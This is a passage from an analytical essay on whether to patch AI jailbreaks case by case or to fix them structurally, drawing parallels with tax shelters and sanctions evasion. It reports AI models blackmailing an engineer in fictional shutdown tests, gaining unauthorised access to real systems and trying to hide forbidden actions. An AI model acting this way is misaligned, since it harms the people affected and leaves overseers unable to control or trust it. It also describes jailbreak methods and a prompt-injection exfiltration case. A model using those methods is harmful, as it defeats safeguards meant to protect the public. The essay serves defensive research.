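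Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed Amazon's evidence with the government and found that less capable models, including some from other companies, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including a small one of its own, could also write the same demonstration.

Anthropic patched the loophole anyway by training a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and sends blocked requests to an older model. The new filter also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users got Fable back on 1 July, 19 days after losing it.

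Most of these details come from Anthropic, which had an interest in presenting the jailbreak as minor. By its account, government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. Its comparison with other models is more useful evidence, because anyone who has Amazon's report can repeat it. If the comparison is right, the patch prevented very little harm, because an attacker could have got the same help from other models all along. Honest programmers now get more wrong refusals. The 99% figure has the same weakness as the 4.3% in ARES, since it measures success against one known technique.

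The episode also changed how developers work with the government. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that, according to a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, tell the government about malicious activity and work with it on future releases. In late June, the government also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group. A developer that could lose its main product over any jailbreak has a strong reason to block too much.

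### Rating jailbreaks by severity

Software companies rate each flaw on a common scale and repair the worst first. AI developers had no such scale when the Commerce Department acted, so Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

Anthropic published an early draft soon after Fable's return. It places each cybersecurity jailbreak on one of five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The level depends on four scores:

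- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many different attacks it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it

A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is rated level 0, whatever its other scores would be. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the developer has no quick fix, or if a single answer is dangerous enough, such as one revealing an unknown critical flaw in software that millions of people use.

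The draft illustrates the rating with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in a common piece of software, disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would be level 0 today because every security scanner already detects it. The Amazon jailbreak, as Anthropic describes it, would probably also be at or near level 0.

A scale like this could make patching more selective. If a developer immediately patches every reported jailbreak, false positives build up even when the jailbreaks were harmless. With a rating, the developer can leave a minor jailbreak alone until it has a precise fix, and keep emergency measures for serious ones. For the worst class, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity. It also set up a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks.

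The draft measures what an attacker gains from a jailbreak against what other available models can do, so one badly guarded rival lowers the rating of jailbreaks in every model of similar ability. This makes sense for a single incident, because the attacker does gain less. But if every developer reasons this way, each can point to the others as grounds for not repairing its own model.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system of its own. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares it to CVSS, the usual scale for software vulnerabilities. The system takes into account how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. A common scale would have given Anthropic and the Commerce Department a way to say exactly what they disagreed about in June, though governments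 may hesitate to rely on one written by the companies under scrutiny.

### Starting with a filter that blocks too much

Patches usually make a rule broader over time. Anthropic instead narrowed Fable's biology filter, which blocked nearly every biology question when the model came out. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the filter started out broad because the model could have given real help to someone developing a biological weapon, and waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months.

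By early August the company had rewritten the rules for what the filter should block, asked experts to comment on them, and retrained the filter on new examples. In its tests, the system diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Fable could now explain laboratory results and symptoms, for example. The system still diverted questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, which left Fable unusable for professional biologists.

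This approach makes the filter's mistakes much easier to find. A student who can't get an answer about cell division will complain, and the developer can then correct the filter, whereas someone who gets forbidden help from a filter that blocks too little will keep quiet. In the learning model with the official and the ten features, the guarantee depended on finding out which decisions were wrong, and here users supply that information by complaining.

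But complaints only create pressure to loosen the filter. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally blocks dangerous biology, though the 85% figure doesn't show whether it also became easier to jailbreak.

### Whether jailbreaks cost more than they used to

The best evidence that patching works comes from the UK AI Security Institute, whose experts attack models by agreement with the companies that make them. They looked for a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse in two leading models released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. They needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public jailbreak to the earlier model. The later model took them more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and they had to invent a new jailbreak.

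This is progress by one test of convergence, because each success takes the attacker much more effort, but not by the other. Both jailbreaks worked about equally well, and the institute says its universal jailbreaks get answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. It had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

The increase is also limited to certain models and subjects. Biological misuse is among the most heavily defended areas, and the institute often found it much easier to get models to comply with other harmful requests. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could look up worked on some very recent systems. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of the institute's attacking team, gives times for the latest models that range from about 30 minutes for some companies' models to about five hours for others.

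More capable models are not automatically harder to jailbreak. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance. The institute concludes that resistance depends mostly on how much work a company puts into defending its models. It links the biggest gains to extra layers of defence, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters trained from written rules.

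Cybersecurity defences may since have improved too. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, the same team recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. This is close to the time needed for biology a year earlier, but one figure for each subject isn't enough to show a trend. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation like this could bring the human time needed for a jailbreak back down, even if the computing costs more.

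For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI measured the dollar cost of jailbreaking four leading models. It broke known jailbreaks into their basic parts, combined the parts automatically, and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

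| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 (for cyberattacks alone, $24) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; over $14,000 |

These dollar amounts are estimates of what an attacker who has FAR.AI's own tools and makes little effort would spend, not market prices. For some models, expert attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also tested only a sample of the possible attacks. The ranking is more reliable than the dollar amounts because FAR.AI tested all four models with the same attacks under the same conditions.

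Every weakness that FAR.AI found belonged to a known class that other developers already defended against. The cheap models were therefore vulnerable because their developers had not yet added such defences, not because the attackers were unusually clever.

Uneven defences also make it easy for jailbreakers to switch to a less protected model. If Anthropic made Fable ten times as hard to jailbreak, someone who would accept help from any of the four models could still get it for $58. The extra work on Fable would protect the public only from people who need something that the weaker models can't do. Oil traders similarly switch flag registries when one starts to turn ships away, but a jailbreaker can switch models in minutes.

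More recent results also differ between companies. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by a company that runs public jailbreak competitions, estimates the chance that a single attempt gets forbidden help. For chemical weapons, the figure is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both tested in November 2026. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 50 tries against Astra and about 12 against Neon. In practice they aren't independent, because attackers learn from failures and companies can close suspicious accounts. But even a low failure rate can be too high if attempts take little effort and nobody tracks how many are made.

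Open-weight models limit what this work can achieve. The UK AI Security Institute cites estimates that they are four to eight months behind the best closed models. Once an open model can do what a closed one does, an attacker no longer needs to jailbreak the closed one. In the institute's view, strong refusals can still delay when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available, giving others time to prepare.

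### How much a fast patch helps

A jailbreak is useful to an attacker only until someone patches it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) includes this in a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated limit. The paper's hypothetical developer looks for new jailbreaks in its filters' records and on the internet, pays people who report them, and buys them on black markets. It adds whatever it finds to the training data and updates the model and filters every 24 hours.

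Quick repair matters because some kinds of large-scale harm take a beginner weeks or months of work. The beginner asks a question, tries out the answer and returns with another question. In the example, experts judge that the beginner would gain nothing from more than three answers a day, so a jailbreak that lasts one day provides about three useful answers. Suppose the project needs 60 answers, and each new jailbreak takes seven hours to find, as in the UK institute's harder test.

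| Time until the patch | Useful answers per jailbreak | Jailbreaks needed | Hours spent finding them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 3 | 20 | 140 |
| One week | 21 | 3 | 21 |
| 30 days | 90 | 1 | 7 |

The 60 answers are invented, but in general, faster patching means the whole project takes more work, even if each jailbreak is as easy to find as before.

This works only if a patch also stops near variants. Suppose the first jailbreak takes the attacker seven hours, but altering it after each daily patch takes only 15 minutes. Twenty jailbreaks then take about 12 hours, instead of the 140 they would take at seven hours each. Clymer and colleagues suggest a test that would help to measure how well patches stop variants. When a tester finds a jailbreak, the developer makes several altered versions, gives each to a different tester, and treats each as a separate trial of the patching process.

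The developer must also find out that a jailbreak exists. This is one reason Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable, although it says the policy hurts its dealings with customers.

Daily repairs are technically plausible, at least for small models. One full pass of ARES, including the search for failures, took about 13 hours on eight graphics processors. Retraining the largest models takes far more computing, and a developer that retrains daily has little time to check for false positives. The Fable patch took more than two weeks, though part of that time was spent reviewing the evidence with the government. Nobody could use the jailbreak while the model was switched off.

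Besides daily patches, the safety case relies on the developer repairing the safeguards or restricting access to the model within a month if the estimated risk is heading over the limit. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats every safeguard. In their example, the risk passed the limit only after three months, because beginners needed that long to make use of the answers, so a response within a month would be fast enough. Both periods are illustrations, and a real developer would have to justify its own.

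Clymer and colleagues leave open what to do about harm that takes only a few answers from an AI. Someone who wants to break into a company may need just one working exploit and can use it the same afternoon. A patch the next morning will stop the next attacker, but it comes too late to prevent that break-in.

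## Fixes to AI systems that do not depend on recognising each attack

To stop a new jailbreak the first time someone uses it, a developer needs a safeguard that works against jailbreaks nobody has reported yet. One way to build it is to describe the harm it should prevent instead of the attack. However someone asks for a nerve agent recipe, a useful answer has to contain the recipe.

### Filters trained from written categories

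Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters built from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. It permits recipes for mustard, for instance, but not for mustard gas. Anthropic has its model Claude write many requests and answers for each category, translate them into other languages and rephrase them in the style of known jailbreaks. The company then trains two filters on this material, one to screen what users send and the other what the model returns.

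These filters belong around the second step of the four-step scale, because they block classes of content. A developer can add a class by describing it and generating examples, without waiting to collect real attacks. But the filters still learn from examples, so they can miss forbidden content unlike anything in their training data.

In the first large test, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to make a model guarded by filters answer ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. Nobody succeeded, despite a reward of up to $15,000. However, this prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power to be practical. Anthropic then built a version that needed less computing power and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, which succeeded 86% of the time against the unguarded model and 4.4% of the time against the guarded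 one. The filters increased the computing power used by 23.7%. They also raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points, but in a sample of 5,000 conversations a difference that small could be chance.

In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack the filters for a week by trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got at least one answer spent about 3,700 hours in total. Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days, but then four people did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Successful tricks included ciphers and code words, such as "water" for the nerve agent soman.

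The demonstration was easier for attackers than real life. They learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the recipe out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, so nobody had to find a second jailbreak after a patch.

### Judging the request and the answer together

Further attacks exposed a weakness in filtering requests and answers separately. An attacker can scatter the pieces of a forbidden question through a long computer program and ask the model to put them together, so that the request looks like ordinary code. An attacker can also tell the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavourings", so that the answer resembles a cooking recipe. Detecting the harm requires reading the request and the answer together.

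Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore replaced the two filters with one that reads the answer alongside the request while the model is still writing. This works against new code words as well as known ones, because attackers usually have to explain a new code word to the model, and the filter now reads that explanation too. Questions split into scattered pieces also become easier to spot once the model starts to reassemble them.

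Attackers found 13 serious jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts against the separate filters, and 2 in 226,000 attempts against the combined one. The rate fell by about half, but this could be luck, because even at the old rate 226,000 attempts would have produced only about four. The time attackers needed also suggests that the combined filter is harder to break. Four of the jailbreaks against the separate filters worked on every question and took an average of 27 hours each, while the only such jailbreak against the combined filter took 100 hours.

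The combined filter used 50% more computing than the old pair. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues put a "probe" in front of it, a simple formula that uses the model's internal calculations to estimate whether a conversation is harmful. The probe adds almost no computing because the model performs those calculations anyway. It sends about 5.5% of conversations to a larger filter for a second check, and the final decision combines both scores, so a false alarm from the probe rarely leads to a refusal.

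The table compares the two generations, using the cost estimate in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

| | First generation (2025) | Successor (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of human attack | Over 3,000 on the prototype, about 3,700 in the public test | About 1,700 |
| Universal jailbreaks found | None on the prototype, one in the public test | None |
| Refusals on ordinary traffic | 0.38% | 0.05% |
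| Added computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |

Most of the fall in refusals came from something other than the new design. When Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the first-generation system for comparison, it refused only 0.073% of ordinary traffic.

The absence of a universal jailbreak also calls for some caution, because the successor faced fewer hours of attack than the public test involved. An intermediate version had resisted the people Anthropic paid to attack it, until experts from outside that programme found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and a great deal of effort. The UK AI Security Institute's automated attack of February 2026 is another reason to doubt that any such record will last.

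Jailbreaks that get past the filters also make the model's answers less accurate. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 got 74% right normally, but only 32% under one jailbreak that used disguised text and 49% under another. This is a friction of the kind Schizer described, because the version that gets past the filters is worth less to the attacker than the original. But the gap between the two jailbreaks suggests that a patient attacker could find one that reduces accuracy less.

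### Why a filter outside the model can't be perfect

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no efficient filter on requests can work reliably. The theorem covers filters that run much faster than the model and can't see its internal workings, which are both realistic conditions for an outside filter. A filter as powerful as the model would be expensive, and somebody would have to make sure the filter itself was safe.

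The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. One person can make such a puzzle quickly, but everyone else needs a long time to solve it, however many computers they use. In the standard kind, the solver is given a number n that is the product of two secret primes, and has to square another number many times in a row, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n each time.

A toy version has n = 77 and asks for the remainder when 2^1,024, the result of squaring 2 ten times, is divided by 77. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can use a shortcut. They subtract 1 from each factor, multiply 6 by 10 to get 60, find that 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and calculate 2^4 = 16. Everyone else has to do all ten squarings to reach the same answer. With primes hundreds of digits long and billions of squarings, the shortcut still takes a moment, while the long way can take days.

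In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key, and hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in an innocent-looking text. Programs that generate text choose each word partly at random, so the attacker can let the hidden message determine those choices instead. The model recovers the message from the word choices, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it. A filter without time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish this text from a harmless one.

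A second theorem covers filters on answers, and it holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. In its construction, no efficient filter can distinguish harmful answers from safe ones, and the harm appears only when someone acts on a harmful answer.

The theorems show that some models defeat every such filter, but they don't show that filters fail on the models people use. Ball and colleagues admit that the model in their first proof is contrived, because it looks for hidden messages without being told to. Someone attacking an ordinary model would have to explain how to find the messages, and a filter could read that explanation. But they argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often seemed artificial until somebody used them. In 2016 a thief stole more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that experts had regarded as a theoretical curiosity.

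The result gives a reason to look inside the model. The theorem is about requests, so it doesn't apply to Anthropic's probe, which reads the model's internal calculations. The probe may still be unreliable.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

No jailbreak can extract knowledge that a model doesn't have, so one defence is to remove dangerous material from the training data. This belongs at the fourth step of the scale because it takes away what the attacker wants. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. For safety, they used less dangerous facts from the same field as a stand-in.

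The method first searches every training document for words such as "pathogen" and keeps documents with fewer than two matches. A small language model then checks the rest and discards those that seem dangerous. This filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train the main model. A stricter version skips the small model and discards every document with two or more matches, which removed more than 8% of the total. The word list can be crude because the people who wrote the documents weren't trying to get past it. An attacker who later writes a jailbreak can't change what the model was trained on.

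The filtered models, which had 6.9 billion parameters, did no better than chance on one form of the biology test but about as well as unfiltered models on other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the removed knowledge by training the models on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about the subject. The filtered models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 training steps, while earlier safeguards added after training had usually failed within a few hundred. This resistance matters most for open-weight models, which developers can't patch after release.

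In absolute terms, however, 10,000 steps is not much. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and anyone who can run it for that long can run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think the real obstacle is getting good training material. The collection they used, together with its tests, cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

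Later work also treats filtering as a delay. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, and finds that filtering became more effective as models grew. But it warns that much larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. *DETER* (2026) tried to keep medical knowledge out of models and then trained it back in. Under every method tested, including filtering, the models eventually predicted medical papers as well as a model trained on all the data.

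Filtering can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The filtered models answered well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. An agent that can search the web could find such passages itself. Adding a second safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of the dangerous subject, stopped the models from answering from the passage, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. This weakness may be less serious than it seems, since a person who can find the right passage may not need the model to read it.

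The method also seems to work only for precise facts. Other researchers removed insulting and otherwise harmful text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs specialist documents to learn how a virus spreads, but can learn rudeness or a willingness to help criminals from almost any text.

### Access for vetted users

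Removing dangerous knowledge from a model also takes it away from vaccine researchers. One solution is for the developer to give the full abilities only to people it has checked, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. O'Brien and colleagues suggest doing this with a filtered model by keeping the dangerous knowledge in a separate database, which the model could consult only for trusted users. The model's ability to use text it is given, which is a weakness in an open-weight model, would then be useful.

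*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, published by Anthropic in 2026, studies a way to confine knowledge with both good and harmful uses to separate modules inside a model. The developer can switch these modules on or off, so a biologist and a stranger could use the same model with different modules running.

Besides these technical fixes, developers can vet users. Vetting works like a list of approved actions, since anyone the developer hasn't approved is kept out, whatever jailbreak they know. But attackers can get around it without a jailbreak by stealing an approved account, bribing its owner or setting up a company that looks respectable, much as firms under sanctions set up new subsidiaries. Vetting can also exclude legitimate users, such as a student or a researcher in a poor country who has a good reason to ask but no institution to vouch for them.

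Checking users also does not control what a model does on its own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during safety tests. The testers had deliberately switched off the cybersecurity safeguards, and a faulty setup let the models reach the internet.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

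In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an AI agent will read while working for somebody else. A filter can block these instructions only if it recognises them. Developers can instead design the agent so that the hidden instructions cannot determine its actions.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) credits the programmer Simon Willison with the idea of dividing an agent's work between two language models. Google DeepMind's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) turned this idea into a system called CaMeL. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise meeting notes and send the summary to a colleague. The first model sees only this request and writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarised and sends the result. The second model reads the notes and writes the summary, but it can't send messages or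 use any other tool.

If the notes contain a hidden order to forward them to a stranger, the second model may copy it into the summary, but the program has no step that would carry it out. CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add a new branch to the program, though it can affect which of the planned branches the program takes. The guarantee holds for any wording of the attack, so it belongs at the fourth step of the scale.

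Untrusted text can still supply false data. If the program takes the colleague's address from the notes, an attacker could plant a different address there without changing the plan. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL therefore labels each piece of data with its source and permitted readers. Before each action, the system checks those labels against a set of rules. This part of the defence depends on how well the people who write the rules anticipate misuse.

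Under CaMeL, the agent completes fewer tasks because it has to plan everything before it sees any of the data, so it can't easily change course when it finds something unexpected. On a set of 112 professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced the share completed by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), which Willison quotes on his blog, acknowledges that its designs gain security by preventing agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

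In a separate test with planted instructions, CaMeL cut the average success rate of attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of that drop came from two older models. Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack and Claude Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5% of them. For the newest models, the measured benefit was tiny compared with the lost work. The reason to use CaMeL with them is that its guarantee also covers attacks the test didn't include. Such attacks exist, since attackers who adapted their methods in large-scale tests have broken every leading model they tried.

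The guarantee can fail when several agents, each protected by CaMeL, pass messages to one another. In one demonstration by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a coordinating agent asked a database agent for information on job applicants, then told a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague called Julie. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinator treated this text as untrusted but pasted it into its message to the messaging agent, which took the whole message as instructions from its user and sent the data to the outside address.

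They repaired this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, and by keeping untrusted text out of the instruction channel. After that, no attack in the test succeeded. The repair lowered task completion by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models. Even a structural fix may therefore need a patch when people use the system in a new way, though this patch closed the whole class of attacks at once. CaMeL also does not protect against jailbreaks, because it treats all user instructions as trusted.

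### Training on reasons

A developer can also try to make the model itself refuse to do harm in situations nobody anticipated. This is the problem of the cleaning robot and the vases, in which the owner wants the robot to learn a general lesson from a few bans. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas that tempt a model to do wrong, for example by blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 did wrong in 22% of cases.

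They first trained the model on about 10,000 similar stories in which an AI resists, but the rate fell only to 15%. It fell to about 3% when they rewrote the answers so that the AI also reasoned about its values. The actions were acceptable in both sets, so the added reasoning seems to have made the difference.

Even so, training on cases like the test barely improved the model's results in separate audits of its behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training examples it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the broader training described below.

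The training material that carried over best was a set of conversations, quite different from the test, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice. With one twenty-eighth of the data, this set matched the results of training on test-like cases, and the model also did better on a broader audit. The quality of the answers was essential, since the rate of bad behaviour rose to 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles. In another experiment, training on documents about those principles and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories was written to be about blackmail.

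Training of this kind comes closest to the third step of the scale, a standard based on purpose. Kutasov and colleagues consider it sensible to train directly against one specific jailbreak, but not against a test that stands for a much wider failure. They don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. Most of their tests use invented scenarios, which can't cover every real situation.

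Seven months later, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, was gloomier. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also pointed to real misconduct by Claude and other AI systems, including attacks on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

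*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides evidence on the other side. In this study, AI agents developed training methods against ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations and on larger models. But each check measured the fault that the training had targeted. Training against deception may carry over to new kinds of deception without making a model more careful about anything else, which would fit both this result and Lindsey's view.

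In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. This is the hardest evidence to explain away. Anthropic attributed this and the three earlier incidents partly to its models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every new model since Opus 4.5. Those methods may have made Mythos 5 behave better than it otherwise would have, but they didn't teach it to stop when a task led it onto other people's computers.

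## The argument for structural fixes, premise by premise

Congress's cap on easement deductions took the profit out of a shelter that had survived six years on a public list. The American ownership rule for listed firms lasted less than six weeks before the government suspended it. Both were structural fixes, so past success alone can't justify preferring them. The general argument for them has four premises:

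1. A list of forbidden cases leaves the gain from evasion in place.
2. Evaders can search cheaply for near variants of whatever the list forbids.
3. Using a variant costs less than it gains.
4. A structural rule removes the gain at a tolerable cost to legitimate conduct.

If all four premises are true, a rule-maker who keeps adding to a list should be working on a structural fix instead. If a list removes the gain, or if variants are hard to find or impractical to use, patching may end on its own. If structural rules do too much damage to legitimate conduct, lists may still be the best option, even though people will keep finding ways around them.

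### The gain that a list leaves in place

In tax, lists of banned transactions nearly always leave the gain from avoidance in place. Weisbach (1999), in *Line Drawing, Doctrine, and Efficiency in the Tax Law*, describes the usual problem as two fixed points, such as debt and equity, with a continuous range of transactions between them. Wherever the law draws the line, deals just on either side of it are close substitutes with different tax bills.

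For this reason, Weisbach doubted that Section 1259, the rule against shedding an asset's risk without selling it, had achieved much. It made the law considerably more complex but moved the line between holding and selling only a little. He expected taxpayers to avoid the new line about as easily as the old one, and Schizer later found that they often did.

The premise is weaker for sanctions. Oil from a listed tanker still sells, but buyers can demand a discount for the legal risk, so listing tankers can shrink the gain from evasion if buyers are frightened enough. In AI, blocking one jailbreak doesn't change what the model knows, and the answer is worth just as much to the next attacker. As a partial exception, some tricks for getting past a good filter also make the model's answers less accurate.

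### The search for near variants

American investment bankers once found a near variant before the rule they were avoiding had taken effect. In 1969 Congress gave the Treasury the power to define debt and equity. The Treasury proposed regulations in 1980, soon made them final, and then twice postponed their start because of criticism. Meanwhile, as Weisbach recounts, bankers designed a security that counted as debt under the new regulations, although no court would have treated it as debt before and even the Treasury agreed that it wasn't. By the time the Treasury withdrew the regulations in 1983, bankers had already exploited them, and there was also a fear that they would do so again.

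Sanctions evaders can easily find a new company or flag, but not a new refinery or bank. Often they don't need a replacement, because ports keep accepting the sanctioned ships. Jailbreakers can easily find new jailbreaks for some models but not for the best-defended ones, although even there, finding a variant of a patched jailbreak may take much less work than finding a new one.

Defenders of lists can reply that a list doesn't have to end the search for loopholes as long as it keeps up with that search. An official can name a ship or a scheme without designing a new system, and each quick entry gives a variant less time to work. The argument is good when applied to AI developers, who can retrain a filter within days, provided the harm takes longer than that. It is much weaker for the IRS, because courts now require it to complete a full rule-making procedure before it lists a new scheme.

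Lists also help lawmakers see what a structural rule has to cover. When Congress capped easements, it used the same multiple, 2.5, as the IRS listing, and the forms required by that listing had already revealed the size of the business. This benefit justifies starting with a list, but not relying on it for six years.

### When lists make evasion expensive

The premise that a variant costs less than it gains varies most from case to case, and defenders of lists have their best evidence against it. The KSE study showed that American listings forced tankers into longer voyages and transfers at sea, which cost money. If a list makes a variant cost more than it gains, removing the gain is unnecessary.

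Raising costs can also backfire. Until 1996 the American government looked at four features of a business to decide whether to tax it as a corporation, at two levels, or as a partnership, at one. One feature was whether the business could continue indefinitely. A business lacked this feature if a member's death would dissolve it. Planners could arrange this on paper, and the surviving members could still agree to carry on. In 1977 Wyoming created the limited liability company, a legal form that gave its owners most of the advantages of a corporation, and in 1988 the IRS ruled that a Wyoming company of this kind counted as a partnership.

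Weisbach points out that each business spent little on this planning compared with the tax it saved, but that the fees and reorganisations added up to a significant cost for the country. A list that makes evasion more expensive without stopping it does the same kind of damage.

With sanctions, the added costs also depended on a threat of punishment, which buyers took less seriously after a year without any. A market friction, like the one that protected Section 1260, is more reliable because it doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to enforce the law. With jailbreaks, whether added difficulty deters attackers depends on what they want, and someone who wants a weapon may put up with almost any amount of it.

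### What a broad rule costs

The premise that the side effects are tolerable has attracted the most objections. Broad rules block legitimate conduct, as Fable 5's first biology filter did when it blocked students as well as attackers. One reply is that a structural fix need not be so broad that it blocks legitimate conduct, since the easement cap only compares two numbers. False positives come mainly from rules that depend on guessing a person's purpose.

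In tax, a purpose test also doesn't reliably separate shelters from planning that everyone accepts. Choi (2022), in *Beyond Purposivism in Tax Law*, gives examples of ordinary merger structures and tax elections that taxpayers use to claim benefits beyond what the provisions were for. A court that struck down every benefit beyond a provision's purpose would have to strike these down too. Choi thinks it would be more honest to call a deal a shelter if it violates the policy preferences of tax experts, though he grants that experts don't all agree. That may be how people use the word, but a taxpayer can't look up experts' preferences before signing a contract.

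Uncertainty is a more serious objection to general rules in tax than in AI. A taxpayer can owe back taxes and penalties, whereas a user who gets a wrong refusal from an AI model loses some time or a useful answer. Because a tax takes people's property by force of law, the rule of law requires the legislature to define what it is taking. *Does the Use of General Anti-Avoidance Rules to Combat Tax Avoidance Breach Principles of the Rule of Law?* sets out this objection and the usual reply that even the most specific rules leave borderline cases. That is true, but a general rule may leave many more of them.

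Evaders can also game broad rules at their edges, as the clause that defeats the delta test shows. But a rule-maker designing a structural fix can try to put those edges where crossing them is expensive, as with the ownership rule.

Finally, one broad rule gives opponents a single target, as the ownership rule did in the trade talks with China. Lists can also fail politically, but less visibly. The American government stopped adding to its list of tankers in the Russian trade without ever suspending it. How easily a structural fix can be undone depends on who controls it. An agency could suspend the ownership rule on its own, while removing the easement cap would take an act of Congress. A developer that has trained a model without material on dangerous biology can't restore the knowledge by changing a setting.

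### Kaplow, Weisbach and Braithwaite

These objections reflect an older dispute about how precise law should be. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when the law gets its content. A speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour is set before anyone drives, whereas a court decides what a ban on driving "too fast" means when it judges a particular driver.

Rules usually cost more to write, and standards cost more each time someone interprets or applies them, so the better choice depends on how often the question comes up. Suppose a rule costs 100 to design and 1 per case, and a standard costs 10 to design and 4 per case. They cost the same at 30 cases. At 500 cases, the rule costs 600 and the standard 2,010. Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow the law if they can find out cheaply what it requires before they act.

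On this view, a rule is better for an easement deal sold to thousands of investors, and a standard is better for a transaction built once for one company. But an adaptive optimizer changes the calculation by designing the next deal to fall outside the rule. If planners move on after 20 cases, the rule in the example will have cost 120, while a standard would have cost 90.

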